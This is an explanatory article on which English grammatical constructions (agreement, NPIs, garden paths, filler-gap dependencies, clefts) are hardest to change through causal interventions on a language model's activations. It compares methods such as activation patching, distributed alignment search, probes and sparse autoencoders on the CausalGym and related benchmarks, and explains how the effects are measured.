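# Which grammatical constructions are hardest to change by intervening on a language model's internal representations

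## The constructions and the sentence pairs used to test them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. After "The author near the senators", a competent model of English gives "is" a higher probability than "are", although the nearest noun is plural. To do this, the model must represent somewhere that the subject is singular. Researchers look for that place by changing some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it runs and observing the effect on its prediction. If changing one activation turns the expected verb from "is" to "are", that activation plays a causal part in subject-verb agreement. Fitting a statistical tool that can tell from the activation whether the subject is singular or plural does not establish this, because the model may not use that information.

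Which grammatical constructions appear hardest to change depends on the intervention method, how its effect is measured, whether the model has learned the construction, and which test sentences are used. Most of the test sentences discussed here come from two English collections. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks for comparing intervention methods. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) covers only two families of constructions, but with more varied sentences.

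### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. Both studies use Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. The vector has 128 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 512 in the 70-million-parameter model. At first the vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to it.

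A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "senators" can come to reflect the word "author". The MLP block works on each position separately, transforming the information already there. Both read the residual stream, which is the running vector at each position, and add their results to it. The final state of the residual stream at the last token determines the probabilities of the next word.

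The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because, as Arora and colleagues argue, information from the input can reach the next layer only if it is present in the residual stream at some token. So a feature that affects the prediction should appear in every layer, in at least one position. But the residual stream holds only the running total of what the model's components add. Kumon and Yanaka point out that two constructions could depend on different heads and MLP blocks and still produce similar totals, so they also intervene on single heads and on the output of MLP blocks.

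According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts such as "the subject is plural" correspond to linear subspaces of a model's activations, which are vectors of hundreds of numbers. For a feature with only two values, the simplest such subspace is a single direction, with the vectors for singular subjects towards one end and those for plural subjects towards the other. An experimenter who knows the direction can move a vector along it and leave everything else about the vector alone. A growing number of experiments support the hypothesis, but it remains unproven. If a model stored some construction in a more complicated form, a change along one direction could fail even though the model handled the construction well.

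### One intervention, step by step

Take two openings, each with the verb that should follow:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

This is a minimal pair, meaning that the sentences differ only in the feature under study. The singular sentence is the base sentence, where the experimenter wants to change the model's prediction, and the plural one is the source sentence, which supplies the new values.

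The experimenter first runs the model on the source sentence and saves one activation, such as the residual stream at "authors" after the third layer. The experimenter then runs the model on the base sentence and, after the third layer, replaces the vector at "author" with the saved one. The later layers run as usual from the altered state, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" with those from a run without the replacement.

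Full replacement, also known as activation patching, overwrites the whole vector. One-dimensional replacement swaps only the vector's value along one direction and keeps the rest of the base sentence's activation. One-dimensional methods differ mainly in how they find that direction.

If "are" now becomes more probable than "is", the vector at that word and layer carried the subject's number in a form that later layers use. A null result is harder to interpret. Attention heads in the second layer may already have copied the number to "near" or "senators", in which case the intervention came too late. The direction may have been wrong, or the model may never have distinguished the two sentences. Arora and colleagues therefore repeat the test at every layer and every region of the sentence, such as the subject or the preposition. They align the two sentences at the last token of each region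 because the words of a pair can split into different numbers of tokens.

"Senators" is a distractor. It is plural in both sentences, so the swap cannot succeed by changing the noun next to the verb.

### The constructions

CausalGym takes nearly all of its constructions from SyntaxGym, a platform for testing language models' grammatical knowledge. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes the test suites and the linguistics behind them. The examples below come from CausalGym, and a slash separates the two versions of each pair. In both the opening and the next word, the option before the slash belongs to the first version and the option after it to the second.

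Agreement is the simplest case. In one task, the verb agrees with the subject in number, so "The guard/guards behind the managers" continues with "is/are". Two other tasks replace the prepositional phrase with a relative clause, either "that hated the manager" or "that the customers hated". A fourth task tests gender agreement, where "John/Jane walked because" continues with "he/she". Three more tasks test reflexive pronouns, which also agree with the subject but come after a verb, so "The farmer/farmers that loved the actors embarrassed" continues with "himself/themselves". These three tasks use the same three kinds of modifier between the subject and the verb.

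Words such as "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items (NPIs), which need a suitable context, typically a negation. CausalGym's pair is "No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown", followed by "any/some". A negation must govern the NPI, not just precede it. Hu and colleagues contrast "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck" with the unacceptable "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", in which "no" is inside a modifier and so does not govern the rest of the sentence. A model that relied only on a nearby "no" would wrongly accept the second sentence. CausalGym has four NPI tasks, two with "any/some" and two with "ever/never", and the two tasks in each pair use different kinds of relative clause.

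A garden path is a sentence whose opening favours a reading that later words overturn. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers take "kicked" as the main verb until "found" forces them to go back and read it as "who was kicked". In CausalGym, the two sentences of each pair differ in a cue that removes the ambiguity. In one type, the cue is "who was". "The infant who was brought the sandwich from the kitchen" can go on with "by", whereas "The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen" is complete and takes a full stop. In the second type, the cue is a comma. After "While the students dressed, the comedian", the main clause has begun and the next word is "was"; without the comma, the students are dressing the comedian and the next word is "for". In the third type, the cue is the verb. "As the criminal slept the woman" is followed by "was" and "As the criminal shot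 the woman" by "for", because "shot" can take "the woman" as its object and "slept" cannot. Each type also has a longer version with a modifier, such as "who told bad jokes", before the next word, which makes six tasks. None of these sentences actually misleads a reader, because in the ambiguous member of each pair the expected next word continues the favoured reading. The tasks instead test whether an intervention can transfer the cue from one sentence to the other.

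According to *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), which applies the SyntaxGym tests to other models, a subordinating word such as "while" at the start of a sentence should make a second clause more probable and an ending without one less probable. "While the lawyers lost the plans" should therefore be followed by "they", the start of the main clause, and "The lawyers lost the plans" by a full stop. SyntaxGym has four tasks that test this, under the name gross syntactic expectation. The three longer tasks add one modifier to the subject and another to the object. In one of them, the lawyers are "in a long white lab jacket" and the book they studied is about progress in treating cancer. In these three, the contrast is between a comma and a full stop.

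The clefts in CausalGym are pseudo-clefts, sentences that begin with a "what" clause and put the important phrase after "was". The verb in the "what" clause determines what kind of phrase can follow "was". "What the young man did was" must be followed by a verb, such as "make". If "ate" replaces "did", a verb would be wrong, and the contrasting next word is "for". A second task inserts "after the ingredients had been bought from the store" before "was".

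The remaining construction is the filler-gap dependency, which links a fronted word such as "who" (the filler) to the empty place where it is understood (the gap). Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*, set out the four combinations. "I know that the count insulted the hostess yesterday" has neither filler nor gap, and "I know who the count insulted yesterday" has both. Both sentences are grammatical. A filler without a gap ("I know who the count insulted the hostess yesterday") is ungrammatical, and so is a gap without a filler ("I know that the count insulted yesterday"). CausalGym's simplest filler-gap task uses only the two grammatical combinations. "I know that the uncle grabbed" is followed by "him", and "I know what the uncle grabbed" is followed by a full stop.

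Harder versions move the gap further from the filler. The gap can lie in a prepositional phrase, as in "I know that/what the uncle grabbed food in front of", or under several embedded clauses, since grammar sets no limit on the number of clauses between filler and gap. With three levels of embedding, the opening starts with "I know that/what the mother said the friend remarked", continues with a park attendant's report, and then reaches the clause with the gap, "your friend sent". A fourth level adds "the cop thinks" just before that clause. Another task places the whole dependency inside a longer subject. In "The fact that the brother said who the friend trusted", the gap completes the inner clauses, so the main verb "was" can follow immediately. CausalGym misleadingly lists one task as a subject gap. Its example, "I know that/who the uncle grabbed food in front of", also has the gap in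 a prepositional phrase and differs from the prepositional-phrase example above only in using "who" instead of "what". Scores on that task therefore don't measure anything about true subject gaps, such as "I know who grabbed the food".

These pairs are not equally strict. Agreement rules out one of the two verbs, but "The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen" can end there or continue in many ways, so the full stop is only a likely continuation. NPI pairs are asymmetric. "Any" is wrong after "The consultant", but Kumon and Yanaka note that whether a context licenses "any" has little to do with the word it is compared with. They also criticise SyntaxGym's test of subject gaps because it compares probabilities before anything ungrammatical has appeared; "You remember who the businessman" can still begin a grammatical sentence. An intervention that moves a prediction from "by" to a full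 stop calls for the same caution, because it changes what the model expects, which is weaker than a rule of grammar.

### How CausalGym turns test suites into tasks

SyntaxGym was designed to test a model's output probabilities without examining or changing its internal representations. Each of its suites contains a few dozen items, and each item usually has four versions that combine the feature under study with a second one. An agreement item, for example, has "The author near the senators is good", the same sentence with "are", "The authors near the senator are good", and the same sentence with "is". The test checks whether the probabilities at the verb are in the right order.

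This format has two defects for interventions. The first is that grammar tests usually contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The author near the senators is" and "The author near the senators are". The words before the verb are identical, so the model computes the same activations for both and there is nothing to swap. An intervention needs two different openings, each with its own correct next word, so that there is a feature to take from the source sentence and a definite word towards which the prediction should move. Arora and colleagues therefore keep the two grammatical versions of each item and discard the ungrammatical ones. They also hold the distractor constant, whereas in the original item "senators" becomes "senator" when "author" becomes "authors". They chose SyntaxGym over BLiMP, another well-known set of minimal pairs with far more examples, because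 SyntaxGym's format yields pairs of grammatical sentences with little adaptation.

The second defect is size. Fewer than 50 items per suite are too few to train a direction and then test it on fresh sentences. Since all items of a suite share the same sequence of regions, CausalGym treats each region as a slot and recombines the contents across items. To make a pair, the program:

1. picks two different values of the feature, for instance singular and plural;
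2. draws a matching subject and a matching next word for each value;
3. draws one filler for every remaining slot and puts it into both sentences.

The researchers removed by hand the options that would have produced doubtful English. For each task, they sampled 200 pairs for training and 50 for evaluation, then doubled both sets by swapping the base and source in each pair, so that the intervention has to work in both directions. No evaluation sentence appears in the training set, though its words may, because both sets come from the same slots.

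The original release of SyntaxGym had 33 suites. The requirement that both sentences in a pair be grammatical eliminated two of them, both on center embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Hu and colleagues give the example "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated", which they compare with a version that has the same opening, "The painting that the artist", but the verbs in the wrong order. Moving the test to the second verb, where Wilcox and colleagues found most of the difference in probability, would not help. The partner of "The diamond that the thief stole" (next word: "glittered") would be "The diamond that the thief glittered" (next word: "stole"), which is unacceptable because thieves do not glitter and diamonds do not steal. Center embedding therefore provides no pair of acceptable sentences and is absent from any ranking based on CausalGym, however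 easy or hard it might be to change.

Arora and colleagues also merged six suites on reflexive pronouns, which had treated the genders separately, into three, and added the new task on "he" and "she". That gives 29 tasks: four on agreement, seven on licensing (three with reflexives and four with NPIs), six on garden paths, four on subordination, and eight on long-distance dependencies (including two on clefts). These tasks cover only part of English grammar, so the hardest construction in CausalGym may not be the hardest in English. Hu and colleagues compared their suites with an introductory syntax textbook and found that the suites covered 16 of its 47 phenomena.

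### A narrower choice of constructions with more varied sentences

Kumon and Yanaka asked instead whether a model uses the same internal parts for all members of a grammatical family. They therefore covered only two families, testing seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts that license NPIs. In the table of their examples, the slash again separates the two members of each pair, and a dash marks an absent word.

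| Construction | Opening | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | The man knows who / that the teacher liked | . / her |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | The boy wondered who / if the doctor admired | . / him |
| Main-clause question | Then, who / – did the girl choose | ? / them |
| Relative clause | The customer who / and the lady sounded like | . / me |
| Cleft | It was the man / clear that the boss scared | . / him |
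| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Topicalization | Actually, the kid / – the guest hated | . / them |
| Conditional | The host will sleep if / while the guest eats | any / some |
| Negative determiner | No / The patient have liked | any / some |
| Scope of "only" | Only / Even the boys have | any / some |
| Quantifier | These are all / some of the students who showed | any / some |
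| Embedded yes-no question | The senators wonder whether / know that the man has found | any / some |
| Simple question | Has / – the actor sold | any / some |
| Superlative | This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked | any / some |
| "Only" as adjective | They are the only / upset teachers that makes | any / some |

A filler-gap dependency is a structural relation between separated parts of a sentence, while NPI licensing depends on both structure and meaning, and linguists do not agree on a single rule for it. An early account held that NPIs need a downward-entailing context, where a statement about a class also holds for any part of that class, as "No student smokes" implies "No tall student smokes". But questions also license "any", and they do not fit this rule. There is thus no strong reason to expect an intervention that works after "No" to also work after "if".

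The sentences vary mostly in their words, which a program draws from a vocabulary of 4,275 to fill the templates. The filler-gap constructions use several different fillers, and most constructions have several possible next words. The NPI constructions allow only "any" and "ever" on the licensed side, because no other items fit all eight contexts. Each construction has 200 training pairs and two test sets of 50 pairs, doubled by swapping the sentences in each pair, as in CausalGym. One test set shares its template and vocabulary with the training pairs. The other uses a different template and shares no vocabulary with them. Sentences such as "Paris/Rome is the capital of", followed by "France/Italy", serve as a control. Their related words are about as far apart as those in the grammatical pairs, but the link between them is factual.

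The sentence pairs are varied because a narrow template can make a construction look easy to change for reasons unrelated to its grammar. If "who" is the only filler, an intervention may change how the model processes the word "who", and a researcher could mistake that for a change in how it processes filler-gap dependencies in general. If every pair ends in the same next word, the intervention may simply make that word more or less likely. The risk is greatest for methods that train a direction to produce the desired output, because training will exploit any shortcut the sentences allow. In Kumon and Yanaka's experiments, such directions failed on the test set with new vocabulary.

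Automatic generation left agreement errors in two of the openings in the table ("No patient have liked", "teachers that makes"). Each error appears in both sentences of its pair, so it does not create a false contrast, but the model is still processing faulty English. As a check on their artificial sentences, Kumon and Yanaka also extracted 20 sentences with embedded questions from a corpus of real text and found the same pattern of results. They did not run this check on the NPI constructions.

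## Choosing an intervention

An experimenter has to decide how much of an activation to replace and, if only part of it, which part. This choice can reverse which constructions are harder to change. In the smallest Pythia model, Arora and colleagues shifted predictions further in the "any/some" tasks than in subject-verb agreement when they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to produce the desired next word. They shifted predictions further in agreement when they used a linear probe, a classifier that only learns to read the feature from the activations.

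### One-dimensional replacement

Let f(b) be the activation from the base sentence, f(s) the matching activation from the source sentence, and a a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product f(b)·a multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It gives the value of f(b) along a. One-dimensional replacement then computes:

new activation = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

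The bracketed expression is the difference between the two sentences' values along a, and the intervention moves the base activation along a by that amount.

Two-dimensional activations are enough to show the calculation. Let f(b) = (1, 2), f(s) = (3, 1) and a = (0.6, 0.8).

- The base value along a is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2.
- The source value along a is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
- The difference is 0.4, so the activation moves by 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32).
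- The new activation is (1.24, 2.32).

Its value along a is now 2.6, as in the source sentence. The value along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at 0.4. Full replacement would have produced (3, 1) and changed that value to −1.8.

The formula works only if a has length 1, so a longer vector needs rescaling first. For example, (3, 4) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8) but is five times as long, so it would move the activation 25 times too far. The sign of a makes no difference, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which end of the direction stands for "plural".

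The swap can change the prediction only if the two sentences have different values along the direction a and the later layers respond to a change along it. A direction can meet only one of these conditions. Most methods for finding the direction use only the difference between the sentences, while DAS uses the effect on the output.

### Seven ways to find the direction

Arora and colleagues compare seven methods. For each task, they fit a separate direction at every layer and sentence region, using the same 400 training examples (200 pairs, each used in both orders). In the table, "labels" means the next word that fits each sentence, such as "is" or "are".

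| Method | What it learns from | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | Activations, labels and the model's output | The one that best produces the source sentence's next word |
| Linear probe | Activations and labels | The weights of a classifier |
| Difference in means | Activations and labels | From one class average to the other |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Activations and labels | Difference in means, adjusted for the spread within each class |
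| Principal component analysis | Activations | The one along which activations vary most |
| 2-means clustering | Activations | From the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other |
| Random | Nothing | Arbitrary |

Only DAS uses the model's output during training. The probe, difference in means and discriminant analysis use the correct next word to sort the sentences into two classes, but they don't use the probability the model gives that word.

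**DAS** begins with a random direction and improves it as follows:

1. Take a batch of four training examples. For each one, run the model on the base sentence and apply one-dimensional replacement along the current a.
2. Read off the probability p that the altered model gives to the source sentence's next word.
3. Compute the loss, which is −log p added up over the examples. A probability of 0.1 contributes about 2.3 to the loss and a probability of 0.9 about 0.1.
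4. Work backwards through the later layers to find how a small change in a would alter the loss, and adjust a to reduce it. The model's own weights stay fixed.

One pass through the 400 examples takes 100 such steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, is 0.005, five times the usual value. With so few steps, the usual rate left the direction unfinished. In the 70-million-parameter model it produced an average log odds ratio of 5.6, compared with 7.6 at the higher rate. (On this measure, 0 means no effect.)

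A **linear probe** multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct class as probable as possible, and the weights then serve as a direction for the intervention. The direction's effect depends heavily on regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. In the same model, the average effect was 1.7 without a penalty and 2.7 with a suitable penalty on the squares of the weights. A penalty on their absolute values, which drives many weights to zero, reduced the effect to below 0.8.

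Arora and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that many directions separate 400 similar sentences perfectly, and an unpenalised classifier may find one that the model does not use. A very strong penalty on the squared weights moves the classifier's direction towards the difference in means. For models above 70 million parameters, the researchers trained probes with two penalty strengths and reported the better result, which may slightly overstate the probe's performance.

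**Difference in means** subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Each pair contributes one sentence to each class, so the result equals the average difference within a pair, and whatever the two sentences share cancels out. For agreement, the method averages "authors" minus "author", "guards" minus "guard" and so on.

**Linear discriminant analysis (LDA)** starts from the same difference but multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class. This favours directions with little variation. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 along one axis and 0.2 along another, with within-class variances of 4 and 0.01. LDA then gives (2/4, 0.2/0.01) = (0.5, 20), which points almost entirely along the second axis. This direction separates the classes well because the second axis has little noise, but it is a poor choice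 for an intervention because a swap between two typical sentences moves the activation by only 0.25, compared with about 2 for difference in means. This may be why LDA barely outperformed random directions in CausalGym, although it uses the labels.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most. At a subject noun, that direction may reflect the difference between "author" and "guard" more than the difference between singular and plural. PCA should do better where the two versions differ in a function word, as with "While the" and "The". The results for the smallest Pythia model fit this explanation. PCA was nearly as effective as difference in means on the three longer subordination tasks, but only about an eighth as effective on agreement across a prepositional phrase. Averaging several principal components made the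 results worse.

**2-means clustering** divides the activations into two groups, each as compact as possible, and takes the difference between their centres. Like PCA, it can miss the feature, because the clearest division of the activations may be unrelated to it.

A **random direction** provides the baseline. In a 512-dimensional space, it accounts for on average 1/512 of the squared distance between two activations, so swapping their components along it should have almost no effect.

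### Replacing a whole component

Full replacement sets the new activation to f(s), which requires no direction and no training. Its effect therefore cannot come from a direction overfit to the desired word. However, it is imprecise because it transfers every difference between the two activations. At the subject noun, that includes everything that distinguishes "authors" from "author" as words. A successful swap shows that the vector contained the feature, but not whether the feature occupied one direction or many.

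Full replacement is guaranteed to succeed in two cases. If the base and source sentences differ in a single token, replacing that token's vector before the first layer turns the base sentence into the source sentence. Replacing the last token's vector after the final layer substitutes the source sentence's prediction for the base sentence's. In both cases, the effect is as large as the difference between the model's predictions for the two sentences, so it is small if the model hardly distinguishes them. Between these two points, full replacement shows which positions and layers carry the information.

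Replacing a vector's value along one direction, as DAS does, can have a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect of DAS on the "any/some" tasks was more than eight times that of full replacement. DAS can pick a direction that strongly affects later layers and leave out other differences between the sentences that would weaken the effect. Its score can therefore exceed anything that the source sentence would produce in the model.

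Kumon and Yanaka apply full replacement to four kinds of activation, and each answers a different question.

Replacing the residual stream vector at one token and layer tests whether the information has reached that token by that layer, but it cannot identify the components that put it there.

*Attention output.* Replacing the combined output of a layer's attention heads tests whether that layer brings in the information from other tokens, but not which head is responsible.

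Intervening on a single attention head tests one path that carries information between tokens. A weak effect does not prove that the head is irrelevant, since other heads may carry the same information and continue to supply the base sentence's version.

Replacing an MLP block's output tests whether the block's processing at that position contributes to the prediction. The replacement doesn't change what the residual stream already contained, so it can have little effect even where the feature is fully present.

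Kumon and Yanaka also trained one-dimensional DAS directions at several of these sites. In the attention output, the trained directions had less effect than full replacement, particularly in the early and middle layers, even on sentences with familiar vocabulary. Using only DAS there would therefore overstate the later layers' role. The two methods agreed more closely on single heads, and Kumon and Yanaka suggest that DAS may be better suited to heads.

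### AlterRep, an earlier method without a source sentence

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) and tested it on BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word using the context on both sides. AlterRep changes a feature without taking values from a second sentence.

The feature they altered was whether a word lies inside a relative clause. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If the model uses the clause boundary to find the subject, an intervention that makes the hidden verb's position look as though it were inside the clause should lead the model to favour "are", which agrees with "officers".

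The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They removed the classifier's direction from the activations, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until they had eight directions at right angles to one another. They used only past-tense training sentences so that the directions would not encode number agreement. To make a position look "inside", they took its value along each direction, gave it the sign for "inside", and multiplied it by 4. They used the opposite signs for "outside". In both cases, they left the rest of the activation unchanged.

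In the 12-layer version of BERT, the "inside" intervention raised the probability of the wrong verb in the middle layers, as predicted, by up to 14 percentage points. The "outside" intervention lowered it by at most 2 points, but the probability started at only 8%, so it had little room to fall. On sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the reduction reached 16 points. The intervention made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Random sets of directions did not reproduce the pattern.

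Classifiers could detect the clause boundary in every layer of BERT, but changing its representation affected agreement as predicted only in the middle layers. This is direct evidence that a model can encode a grammatical feature in a layer where it has no measurable effect on the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues are more cautious about interpreting failed interventions, because the later layers are non-linear and may transform the altered activation in ways a linear method cannot anticipate.

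AlterRep also makes much larger changes than one-dimensional replacement. In the worked example above, the base activation had a value of 2.2 along a. Reversing its sign and multiplying by 4 would give −8.8, while one-dimensional replacement uses 2.6, a value that occurs in a real sentence. A large enough factor can produce activations that the model never computes from text. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other factors, so their result is less likely to depend on the choice of 4.

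### Sparse autoencoder features and neurons

All the supervised methods above require the researcher to name a feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of candidate features from unlabelled text. For an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and then reconstructs the activation as W_d z + b_d. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and a penalty during training keeps most of z at zero, so that each activation becomes a combination of a few features. The researcher then looks for features that affect a given prediction and changes their values. Testing each one separately would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses this approach to look for grammatical features that several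 languages have in common.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) report separate results for different types of garden path. They studied the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on 24 sentences of each type, using autoencoders with 32,768 features each. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities of two next words, one for each reading, and kept the features with the largest estimated influence on the difference. They then ran the model without the other features to see how much of its original preference remained. A faithfulness score of 1 means the selected features reproduce the preference exactly.

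In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" can be the object of "signed" or the subject of the next clause. For sentences like this, Hanna and Mueller selected 65 features, which alone made the preference more than three times too strong (a score of 3.48). In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of an embedded clause. Here they selected 155 features, which recovered only a fifth of the preference. Scores near 1 required many hundreds of features.

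These figures show that neither preference depends on only a few features. They do not show that one type is harder to change than the other, because in both cases the selection left out features that matter. Hanna and Mueller excluded the type with "The woman brought the mail", which corresponds to the "who was" garden paths in CausalGym, because the model gave little probability to either of the chosen next words when the sentence was unambiguous.

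Individual neurons may be as useful as autoencoder features. Here a neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP block computes before its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the neurons by estimated influence, then replaced the activations of some of them with averages over many sentences. Replacing the activations of about 200 neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, while replacing those of all the other neurons left the preference almost intact.

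Their four tasks covered simple agreement, agreement within a relative clause, agreement across a relative clause, and agreement across a prepositional phrase. The main results are averages over all four, so they don't show which construction was hardest to change.

### More flexible alignments and parasite features

DAS can replace more than one direction at a time. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a general form in which the experimenter rotates both activations into a new coordinate system, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates the result back. Swapping a single coordinate is the same as one-dimensional replacement. CausalGym does not include trained replacement of several dimensions or any non-linear method. Such methods could in principle change constructions that replacing a single direction cannot, but success with them proves less because their training has more freedom.

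*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) demonstrates the problem with a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent model does not follow this rule, yet the researchers trained an intervention on Pythia-1B that swapped information about the subject's gender and changed the number of the verb.

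An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how this is possible. The first coordinate represents the subject's gender (−3 for masculine, 3 for feminine), and the second represents the grammatical number of the upcoming verb (negative for singular, positive for plural). In this example, the later layers ignore gender when they choose the verb. The base activation for "man" is (−3, −1) and the source activation for "woman" is (3, −1), so both produce a singular verb. One-dimensional replacement along the diagonal between the two axes, a ≈ (0.71, 0.71), changes the base activation to (0, 2), which produces a plural verb. The swap converts a difference in gender into a change in number, although the model does not connect the two.

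Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. An ordinary DAS rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so in the example it can change verb number by at most half the difference in gender. A more general linear map avoids this limit because it can read along one direction and write along another. In the experiment, rotation alone had some effect, while a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates had a strong effect across layers.

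To distinguish parasite features from genuine ones, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the trained map found and recorded how the verb changed. For the invented rule, the direction that separated masculine from feminine subjects was perpendicular to the one that controlled the verb. In the same test on genuine number agreement, where the intervention reached a log odds ratio of 4.3, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural verbs.

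Researchers disagree about when such an intervention is misleading. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can succeed by combining a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction does not in itself make an intervention unfaithful. Sutter and colleagues accept that their own gender rule is harmless, since nobody would seriously propose it. The danger lies in plausible hypotheses, such as a link between "no" and "any". A large DAS effect on an NPI task could persuade a researcher that the model has learned this link even when it has not.

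Non-linear maps make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that complex maps achieved high success rates even in randomly initialised networks, while the success of simpler maps rose gradually during training. These experiments used an abstract equality task and a pattern task, so they don't show which grammatical constructions are hardest to change. One-dimensional DAS has the problem too. Arora and colleagues found that it had an effect on the NPI and filler-gap tasks in an untrained Pythia-1B model.

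## Measuring the effect of an intervention

An intervention usually shifts only some of the probability from one prediction to another, such as from "is" to "are". Experimenters have to express that shift as a number before they can compare constructions. Arora and colleagues use the log odds ratio, and Kumon and Yanaka use a variant of it.

### The log odds ratio

Suppose the base sentence is "The author near the senators". In an ordinary run, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" a probability of 0.1. After the intervention, "is" has 0.2 and "are" has 0.4. The odds were 6 to 1 in favour of "is" and are now 2 to 1 in favour of "are". The log odds ratio multiplies these two figures and takes the natural logarithm:

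ln(0.6/0.1 × 0.4/0.2) = ln 12 ≈ 2.48

In general, let y_b be the next word that fits the base sentence and y_s the one that fits the source sentence. Let p be the probabilities in the ordinary run on the base sentence and p* those in the altered run. Then

log odds ratio = ln( p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) )

An intervention with no effect scores ln 1 = 0, and one that pushes the prediction the wrong way scores below 0. Arora and colleagues average the score over the 100 test examples for each task.

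The measure uses the probabilities of only two words. If an intervention damaged the sentence so badly that "is" fell to 0.0002 and "are" to 0.0004, with the rest of the probability going to unrelated words, the score would still be 2.48. The measure also depends on proportional changes, so with "is" held constant, raising "are" from 0.0001 to 0.001 increases the score as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5. The score has no upper limit, because the probability of "is" can always shrink further.

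A cruder alternative is interchange accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the altered model prefers the source sentence's word. It can rank two constructions in the opposite order from the log odds ratio, because near-ties count as easy to change under interchange accuracy but hard under the log odds ratio. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.28 before an intervention and the reverse afterwards, the preference flips but the log odds ratio is only 0.14. If the probabilities instead go from 0.6 and 0.01 to 0.3 and 0.2, the log odds ratio is 3.69 but the preference does not flip.

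### One score for each construction

An experiment on one construction produces a log odds ratio for each region of the sentence at each layer. CausalGym reduces these to one overall score by taking the highest value in each layer and averaging those values over the layers. For example, in a model with three layers, swapping at the subject might give 4, 1 and 0 in successive layers, and swapping at the last word might give 0, 2 and 3. The highest values are then 4, 2 and 3, so the overall score is 3.

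This score allows for information that moves from one word to another between layers, but it is lower for a construction whose information sits at several words in the same layer, because each intervention changes the vector at only one word and the others still carry the base sentence's version. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example from outside grammar, a film review whose positive and negative versions differ in both an adjective and a verb. In an early layer of a small Qwen model, replacing the vector at either word moved the prediction about half as far as replacing the vectors at all positions. A low overall score can therefore mean that a feature is spread across several words rather than resistant to change.

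### The ceiling

Since full replacement at the last word after the last layer reproduces the source sentence's prediction, its log odds ratio compares two ordinary runs, one on each sentence. Suppose that on the source sentence, "The authors near the senators", the model gives "are" 0.5 and "is" 0.05. With the base probabilities from above, full replacement yields

ln(0.6/0.1 × 0.5/0.05) = ln 60 ≈ 4.09

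An intervention that makes the model behave as if it had received the source sentence should produce exactly this value, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the total effect. The intervention that scored 2.48 achieved about 61% of the total effect.

If "is" and "are" instead have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 after the singular subject and 0.28 and 0.27 after the plural one, the ceiling is 0.15. No faithful intervention could score well on such a pair, even if the model stored the subject's number neatly. So a construction can rank last because the model has not learned it. In their detailed tables, Arora and colleagues shade rows grey where the model's accuracy is below 60%, but they include those tasks in the averages.

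The ceiling can be high even when the model gets a sentence wrong. For example, a model might favour "is" by 100 to 1 after a singular subject and by 2 to 1 after a plural one. It gets the plural sentence wrong, but the subject's number changes the odds by a factor of 50, so the ceiling is ln 50 ≈ 3.91.

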